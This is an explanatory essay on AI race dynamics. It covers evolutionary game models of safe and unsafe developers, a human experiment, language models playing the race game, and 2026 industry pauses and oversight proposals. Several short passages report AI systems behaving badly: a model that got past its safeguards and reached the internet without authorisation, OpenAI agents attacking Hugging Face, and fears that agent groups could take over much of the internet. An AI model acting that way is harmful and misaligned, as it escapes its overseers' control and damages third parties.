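Players in the earlier models calculate their best choices from the payoffs and what they expect their rivals to do. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead follow simple strategies and copy others that earn more. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, is used to find out which strategies spread through a population.

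### A race among imitators

Two developers race to complete $W$ steps of work. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost $c$ for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes $s > 1$ steps per round, so it needs only $W/s$ rounds. In each round, they share a market income $b$ in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize $B$, and they split it if they finish together.

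Unsafe developers face two risks. One is a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Its probability is $p_r$ for a developer that is unsafe in every round, and half that for one that is unsafe half the time. The other is detection, which happens with probability $p_{fo}$ in each round. A detected developer loses that round's income but not the prize.

Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's previous choice. It is more forgiving than a developer that uses a grim trigger, because it returns to safety once its rival does.

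The population consists of 100 developers. From time to time, one of them compares its average payoff $f$ with another's payoff $f'$ and adopts the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f' - f)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. At $\beta = 0.1$, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying another that earns 10 more, and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 less. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

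### When does safety spread by itself?

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income from individual rounds, so one can ignore $b$, $c$ and detection. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round. Two safe developers share the prize after $W$ rounds, which gives each $B/(2W)$ per round. Two unsafe developers share it after $W/s$ rounds, and each avoids a setback with probability $1 - p_r$. Both are therefore better off safe if

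$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\,\frac{sB}{2W}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

To find out which strategy spreads, suppose that half the population is always safe and half always unsafe. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. The safe developers earn more on average if

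$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sB}{2W}\right), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

Game theorists call a strategy that passes this test risk-dominant. In a large population, it is more likely to replace the other strategy than be replaced by it.

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are setback risks of 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range below 33 percent the innovation zone, where unsafe development spreads and developers earn more that way. The range above 78 percent is the compliance zone, where safety spreads without regulation. In the dilemma zone between them, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would earn more if they were all safe. Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated both sides of the upper threshold in an earlier version of the model, in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the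 AI Race* (2019). Always-unsafe developers made up 81 percent of the population at a setback risk of 75 percent, and practically none of it at 90 percent.

With these payoffs, mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium once the setback risk exceeds $1 - 1/(2s)$, or 67 percent here, because a lone unsafe developer would then lose more through setbacks than it gained by winning outright. Mutual risk-taking is also an equilibrium, because a safe developer never wins against an unsafe rival. Modeling imitation predicts which equilibrium developers reach. When the setback risk is between 67 and 78 percent, imitators settle on mutual risk-taking, the worse of the two.

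Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. A conditionally safe developer falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round, then moves at the same speed and never catches up.

More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. With $N$ teams, the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one becomes

$$1 - \frac{1}{N H_N s}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N.$$

With five teams, safety spreads by itself only when the risk of a setback exceeds 94 percent, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from the other four.

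The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers win the same prize as two safe ones, but sooner. If they take two thirds of the time, the model counts the prize as worth 1.5 times as much. This makes sense if developers start another race immediately. If they race only once and care about their total earnings, two evenly matched developers gain nothing from taking risks except the saved cost of precautions. Han and colleagues also define social welfare as the developers' average payoff. They find the same thresholds when a setback harms other developers in the race, but don't count harm to anyone outside it.

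### Short and long races

Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and a market income of 4 per round. The prize is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps, where it outweighs everything else, but only 0.01 per step in a race of a million steps, where it hardly matters.

In a long race, developers therefore compare their regular incomes. If precautions cost 1 per round, two safe developers each earn 1 per round, while two unsafe developers each earn 2 if they avoid a setback. Without detection, both are better off being safe if the setback risk exceeds 50 percent. The table gives this threshold and the thresholds above which the two safe strategies spread, calculated from the payoffs with $s = 1.5$.

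| Chance of detection per round | Safety is better for both | Always-safe spreads | Conditionally safe spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | At any risk | 17% |

(The supplement to *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* has a formula that gives 58 instead of 50 percent for the first entry. It uses an unsafe developer's income against a safe rival where it should use the income against an unsafe one.)

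Without detection, conditional safety spreads more easily because a developer that uses it is at a disadvantage only in the first round. With frequent detection, always-safe does better because a safe developer gets the whole market in any round when its unsafe rival is caught.

In both rows, a safe strategy can spread even though two unsafe developers would earn more. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. Without detection, this result depends on a questionable assumption. The payoff formulas in the earlier version give no setback risk to a conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival, even though that developer is unsafe in every round but the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would spread only when that risk was above 50 percent, which is exactly when safety is better for both.

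Developers' beliefs about the length of the race could matter as much as its actual length. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), suggests that belief in a race can make it real through its consequences, and the earlier version warns that announcing that AGI is imminent could lead to fewer precautions. In an article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) advise regulators to estimate how long each race will last, and think it most important to regulate the races that will end soonest.

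### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) extends the model to punishments for unsafe developers, such as taxes, and rewards for safe ones, such as subsidies. The thresholds for a short race show why punishments and rewards can have different side effects.

Suppose a sanction slows unsafe developers from 1.5 steps per round to 1.2. Safe development then spreads when the setback risk is above 72 percent, instead of above 78 percent, so a race with a 75 percent risk becomes safe. But in a race with a 25 percent risk, developers remain unsafe, and the slowdown cuts their earnings from 12.5 percent more than two safe developers would earn to 10 percent less.

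Suppose instead that a subsidy speeds up safe developers from 1 step per round to 1.2. Safety then spreads above 73 percent, so the 75 percent race again becomes safe. The unsafe developers in the 25 percent race keep their speed and earnings. This comparison leaves out the cost of the subsidy.

The group has also studied voluntary pledges, in which developers choose whether to promise to be safe and face a sanction only if they break that promise. Developers in a race where taking risks is worthwhile can decline to sign, so the sanction doesn't slow them down. But if their setbacks also harmed the public, a regulator might want to slow them down.

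### A laboratory race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a related game with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played the part of a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which advanced them by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5. They also earned a small income:

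| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it ended with a probability of 20 percent, so the average length was nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100, and both got 50 if they were level. But the winner, or each of two tied players, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A player who lost the race did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment group.

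In this race, unsafe play earns more per round and helps a player beat a safer rival. It doesn't bring the prize any sooner because, unlike the race in the evolutionary model, this one has no finish line.

### What would two fixed strategies predict?

Let $p$ be the maximum risk, and suppose that players can only be always safe or always unsafe. In a race of average length, two safe players each expect half the prize plus nine rounds of income, or $50 + 9 = 59$. An unsafe player with a safe rival wins 100 and earns 21.6 along the way, but keeps it only with probability $1 - p$. Each player's expected total is then:

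| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | $121.6\,(1-p)$ | $68\,(1-p)$ |

Against a safe rival, a player earns more by being unsafe if $121.6\,(1-p) > 59$, which means the maximum risk $p$ is below 51.5 percent. Against an unsafe rival, a player earns more by being safe only if $5.4 > 68\,(1-p)$, which means $p$ is above 92.1 percent. So always-unsafe is the only equilibrium below 51.5 percent, always-safe is the only one above 92.1 percent, and both are equilibria in between. Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones once the maximum risk exceeds 13.2 percent.

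Here is how participants actually played from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Equilibria | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | Both unsafe | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | Both safe or both unsafe | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | Both safe or both unsafe | 56.4% |

At the lowest risk, participants made safe choices more than a third of the time, although the benchmark gives them no reason to. At the highest risk, they made unsafe choices more than half the time. Someone who was unsafe in 56 percent of rounds and won would have had about a 51 percent chance of losing everything.

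Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The equilibria alone don't predict a difference either, because both treatments lie between the two cut-offs. Imitation does predict one, because in a population split evenly between always-safe and always-unsafe, always-unsafe should spread below a maximum risk of 66 percent and always-safe above it.

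The 10 percent group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect that was just statistically significant. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and its members came from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The treatment has no significant effect in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

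### Strategies that respond to the rival

The benchmark changes if players can respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add the conditionally safe strategy and a more aggressive version that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. With these strategies available, always-safe is no longer an equilibrium in any of the three treatments. In a nine-round race against an always-safe player, the aggressive copier is unsafe once and finishes half a step ahead. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, its setback risk is 10 percent and its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for an always-safe player.

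At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to be conditionally safe, partly because losers face no setback. A conditionally safe player with an unsafe rival finishes half a step behind and is guaranteed an income of 16.6 over nine rounds. If it matched its rival from the start, it would tie for the prize, but its expected payoff would be only 6.8. The player therefore does better by deliberately staying behind, which is odd for a model of a race.

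If success strongly influences imitation, the four-strategy model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent and almost no unsafe play at 90 percent. Actual play shows no such drop. The model fits the data best when payoffs hardly affect imitation, so that someone has only a 62 percent chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 more, compared with 50 percent if payoffs had no influence. The fit is therefore rather weak evidence that people choose among these strategies based on payoffs.

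### Did falling behind make people take risks?

Neither the change in risk from 60 to 90 percent nor participants' attitudes to risk (measured by a choice among gambles) explained the results, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. The clearest was that people tended to choose the unsafe option after their rival had. In one of their main regressions, if a player has just been safe, a rival's unsafe choice raises the player's odds of turning unsafe by about 90 percent, for example from a probability of 50 percent to 66 percent.

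The size of this effect is uncertain. Some pairs played less safely than others throughout, which can make two players look as if they were responding to each other. In the regression planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the same choice by the rival raises the odds by only about a third, enough to move a probability of 50 percent to 57 percent. The effect just misses statistical significance.

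The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. If both players were safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This result is barely significant, and it isn't significant when the regression leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who were unsafe in the previous round, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again.

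The effect of a lead is hard to isolate, partly because unsafe choices themselves put a player ahead. Someone inclined to take risks will often be in the lead and will often take another risk, even if the lead has no influence on the choice. To separate the effect of the lead from the player's inclination, an experiment would have to give some players a random head start. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their results don't show cause and effect. The theory that players who are behind take risks may still be right, but their experiment gives it only limited support.

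### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game by describing the rules and the current state of the race in a prompt and asking for a choice. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model raced against a copy of itself.

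Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average of 56 percent, at 54 percent, and the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table gives their unsafe choices over whole races, with 20 players per model at each level of risk:

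| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average of 33 percent unsafe choices suggests that it was also almost always safe at 60 percent risk. It therefore came close to the better equilibrium of the two fixed strategies in each treatment. But coordinating with a copy of itself may be easier for a model than coordinating with a different player. These races don't show how it would respond to a rival that was unsafe once and then kept its half-step lead.

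Pham and colleagues sorted all players by their choices and positions in the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano showed one of three patterns in 95 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 5 always showed one of two. The paper's title is based on this result. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets 340 different people against 60 runs of a single model, and one person who played 60 times might also be fairly repetitive.

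Players with similar averages can make their choices for different reasons. The rival's previous choice best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but none of these factors predicted its choices well.

Instructions had a much larger effect than any of this. In some prompts, Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the seven models tested this way, two of which were not among the original seven. The results for language models therefore depend partly on how researchers wrote the prompts. In people, measured willingness to take risks was almost uncorrelated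 with unsafe play.

### Larger races

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using only the two OpenAI models. In the evolutionary model, each additional competitor makes it harder for safety to spread. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. However, adding players also changes the income per round and the length of the prompt, so these races don't isolate the effect of competition.

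Without an instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. With the boldest instructions, the pattern reversed, with 63 percent unsafe choices when it was leading or tied and 50 percent when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurred because unsafe play puts a player in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. GPT-5.4-nano's choices varied little with its position.

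### Do the models understand the game?

A model can reply "safe" or "unsafe" without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues therefore tested understanding separately, but with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always looked up the income from a single round correctly. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time.

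Qwen's choices also changed with the description of the game, even when the game itself stayed the same. Pham and colleagues replaced the words for safe and unsafe with the letters P and Q and told different stories about the race. Unsafe play varied by up to 34 percentage points between stories, but when they swapped the letters, the stories made no difference. A larger model might understand the game better, but tests of Qwen can't establish that.

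### Small stakes and private setbacks

In the human experiment, the prize of 100 was worth £2, and the income from one round was worth at most 5 pence. Participants also received a fixed £2 for completing the experiment, and a setback couldn't take away any of their own money. The language models had nothing at stake. People might be more careful if they could lose their company or their lives, or they might compete harder for a larger prize, but neither experiment tests this.

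A setback also harms only the player who suffers it. An unsafe rival can take the prize but can't destroy anything the other player has earned, so the experiments leave out the hazard externality that is central to most of the models of shared disaster. Setbacks come only after the last round, so players never weigh a risk today against the rounds that a disaster would prevent. The experiments therefore don't test whether people become more careful when they have a valuable future to protect.

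It would be easy to run a version in which a setback to either player wiped out the earnings of both. Suppose two tied players faced independent risks. Against an unsafe rival, an always-safe player would then expect $5.4\,(1-p)$ and an always-unsafe player $68\,(1-p)^2$. Both amounts are $1-p$ times what they were before, so the cut-off against an unsafe rival stays at 92.1 percent. The cut-off against a safe rival stays at 51.5 percent, because a safe rival adds no risk. But two safe players would earn more than two unsafe ones once the maximum risk exceeded about 7 percent, rather than 13. Purely selfish players who followed one of the two fixed strategies would have no reason to change their behaviour, so if people played more safely in this version, that would suggest they also care about harming others.

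## Do the models' assumptions fit the race between AI developers?

### Is there one lasting winner?

Many of the models end with a single winner, but in the real race the lead has so far changed often. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines language models' results on many tests into one score. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since GPT-4 lost first place in early 2024, with leaders staying first for a median of about seven weeks.

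But many of these changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. By the scores in Epoch's table, seven models set new records between August 2025 and April 2026. Six were OpenAI's, and the other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, held the record for 23 days. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, the company's first lead since 2024, but Epoch's table puts it 0.3 points behind OpenAI's best model. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is better.

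The followers are close too. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models were four months behind the best closed ones (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

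A company can also prosper without leading. Anthropic had not topped the index for about two years before June 2026, but it raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, it was then worth about $1.5 trillion. Some investors may have been betting that Anthropic would win a larger prize later, but they evidently didn't think it had already lost.

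The race between AI developers looks more like a contest with a new prize in each period than one with a single permanent prize. In the two-period example, the total chance of disaster was higher with a new prize each period, because the firms never stopped competing.

Modellers can reply that the decisive part of the race has barely begun. Gan's race, for example, starts only once AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If a laggard follows the leader's path two months behind, and automated research then makes progress ten times as fast, the laggard will still be two months behind, but those two months will contain as much progress as twenty did before. The leader would have a large advantage for a short time. That advantage would become permanent only if the leader used those two months to shut its rival out, or if its research kept speeding up faster than its rival's.

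Some evidence suggests that research is speeding up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, in November he still thought that AI couldn't yet build its own successor, though it might be able to soon. These are a developer's own judgments, and they concern speed, not whether a lead would last. If leads were becoming permanent, the gaps between companies should be growing. The lag of open models grew only from three months to four, and Epoch measured both lags before the summer.

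### Is the danger known and shared?

In most of these models, the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real developers and experts disagree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose risk judgments Gan used for his calibration, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, though UA.News points out that fewer new models would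 mean fewer orders for his company.

Such disagreement also matters in the models. In the earlier example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms could sustain a safe pace only if the effective hazard of racing was at least 10 percent a year. If one of two equally advanced firms estimates the hazard at 15 percent and the other at 5 percent, the second firm races. The first then gains nothing by slowing down, so it races too. If both had estimated 15 percent, they could have sustained the safe pace.

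Nobody has observed a shared disaster of the kind in the models. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would probably hurt every developer.

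So far, these incidents look more like the survivable failures in Choi and colleagues' model, where firms learn from a rival's accident. Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down and urges every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction that a warning shot wouldn't slow the race. A limited accident could also become a shared loss if governments responded by restricting the whole industry, but the models don't include this.

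### Do safety and performance compete for resources?

Anthropic's behavior in late 2026 suggests that the models' assumptions fit. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

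Safety can also help a company compete. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, safety effort would then attract some of the talent that produces performance.

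Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example has the most influence when the company is near the front, but staying there also encourages its rivals to go faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the example still has some effect when the company isn't leading. Nobody has measured whether rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices more than they copy its speed.

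More capable AI systems can also make safety research more productive. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the systems of the time couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers had little to learn from them about those dangers. He calls today's systems a gold mine for such research. If he is right, a month of delay would help safety research more now than it would have in 2023. In Gan's model and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the pace of safety research doesn't depend on how capable the best AI systems are, so both probably overstate what an early pause would have achieved.

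Slowing down may even save developers money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that it would suit them because each new model costs much more than the last, UA.News reports. In the one-period case solved by hand, almost all of the firms' gain from acting together likewise came from spending less on performance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that development is free, so it omits the motive to save money and may make restraint look harder than it is.

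### Can rivals see each other's progress?

Developers see each other's released models but not the ones they keep to themselves. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, a rival could fall behind or catch up during a four-month delay without knowing it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay before rivals see a new model makes secret racing more attractive.

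As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. The idea comes partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. In September, Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Amodei reported in November that the work had begun.

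Evaluators alone don't give rivals the information they need to respond to cheating. Someone would have to tell the rivals that a company had broken its word, without giving away technical secrets. The evaluators would also have to work at every company that mattered, including the Chinese ones.

Even honest companies would need a common measure of progress. OpenAI has proposed publishing its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison hard. The race models avoid this problem by representing each firm's capability as a single number that everyone reads the same way.

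### Do developers hold back, and only if others do?

Anthropic moved away from restraint in February 2026, when it dropped its pause pledge. By August, though, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the leading developers were behaving like racing drivers under a yellow flag. He noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that they had no formal agreement to slow down.

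After Amodei's September essay, the heads of several rival companies voiced support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on pacing the frontier. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Signing the letter didn't commit any company to slow down. The voluntary White House accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

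Two companies have also paused or delayed training. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got past its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei said the delay was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable.

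A delay of six weeks is nearly as long as the typical model's stay at the top of the Epoch index. But the delay may hurt Anthropic less than its length suggests. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic also released new models in September and November. It objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, but accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors so in October and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

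Anthropic's share price rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, but a stock index was also adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that investors thought the delay would do the company little harm.

Both companies want rules that bind everyone. OpenAI has called for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. This position fits Gan's result that a common rule achieves far more than one lab's promise, but it could also reflect self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from new competitors.

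Antitrust law gives the companies another reason to turn to the government. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, UA.News reports.

### Why can't a pause show which model is right?

A company might delay training for several reasons, which differ mainly in what it would do if a rival sped up:

| Reason for the delay | If a rival sped up |
|---|---|
| It expects its rivals to hold back too | It would resume early |
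| It thinks the danger justifies slowing down alone | It would keep waiting |
| It has a problem of its own to fix, such as weak security | It would resume once it had fixed the problem |
| The delay costs it very little | It would keep waiting until the delay began to cost sales |

When OpenAI paused in September and when Anthropic delayed training in November, the other company was also calling for slower development, so all four explanations predict what happened. The two companies may not have been responding to each other, since both knew about the same incidents and technical progress. The same problem made it hard to tell whether players in the laboratory race were copying each other.

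Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Tech Trenches describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, but the delay in November had no such condition. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader can switch from conditional to unconditional slowing when the hazard rises above the upper cutoff. Amodei says the danger has grown, but Anthropic may also have dropped the condition because a six-week delay sacrificed little, or because it wanted to persuade Congress.

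Anthropic's decision to resume or keep waiting would be more informative if a rival released a much stronger model while Anthropic's security was still below its own standard. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. If Anthropic resumed anyway, that would suggest that its restraint depended on its rivals, while waiting would suggest that it did not. Either decision could have other causes, though, and an outsider would need to know the company's real security standard to judge it.

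### What happened in 43 sessions of a strategy game?

Games with human players can include moves that the equations leave out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising* that three of them ran between 2020 and 2024. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses its policies and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

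The evidence is informal. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They kept a written record of only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied mostly on memory for the rest. In 39 sessions, at least some players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. Their background makes their moves more realistic, but it also means that many already worried about AI risk.

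Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI in the final turn. Each then rolled separately to see whether its system was safe, and one failure was enough to cause a bad ending. This resembles the version of the one-period model in which any firm can cause the disaster.

Companies close to the most advanced level tended to ignore safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it, which is the free-riding the models predict. Players seldom prioritized audits of AI companies, although deception was common. In one example, a company signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then secretly continues.

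Only a few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one broke the agreement. However, a session has a last turn, and in the two-period example threats of future punishment did not work once the end was in sight. Cheating near the end of a session is therefore only weak evidence about a race with no known end.

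In quite a few sessions, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, usually by hacking and sometimes with military force. Stealing the leader's research could also suddenly change who was ahead. Models in which firms choose only how fast to develop leave out both attacks and theft. Some writers have proposed using the threat of sabotage to hold the United States and China to an agreement, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed computing centers and safety research, and gave the teams a strong reason to rush to deploy their systems.
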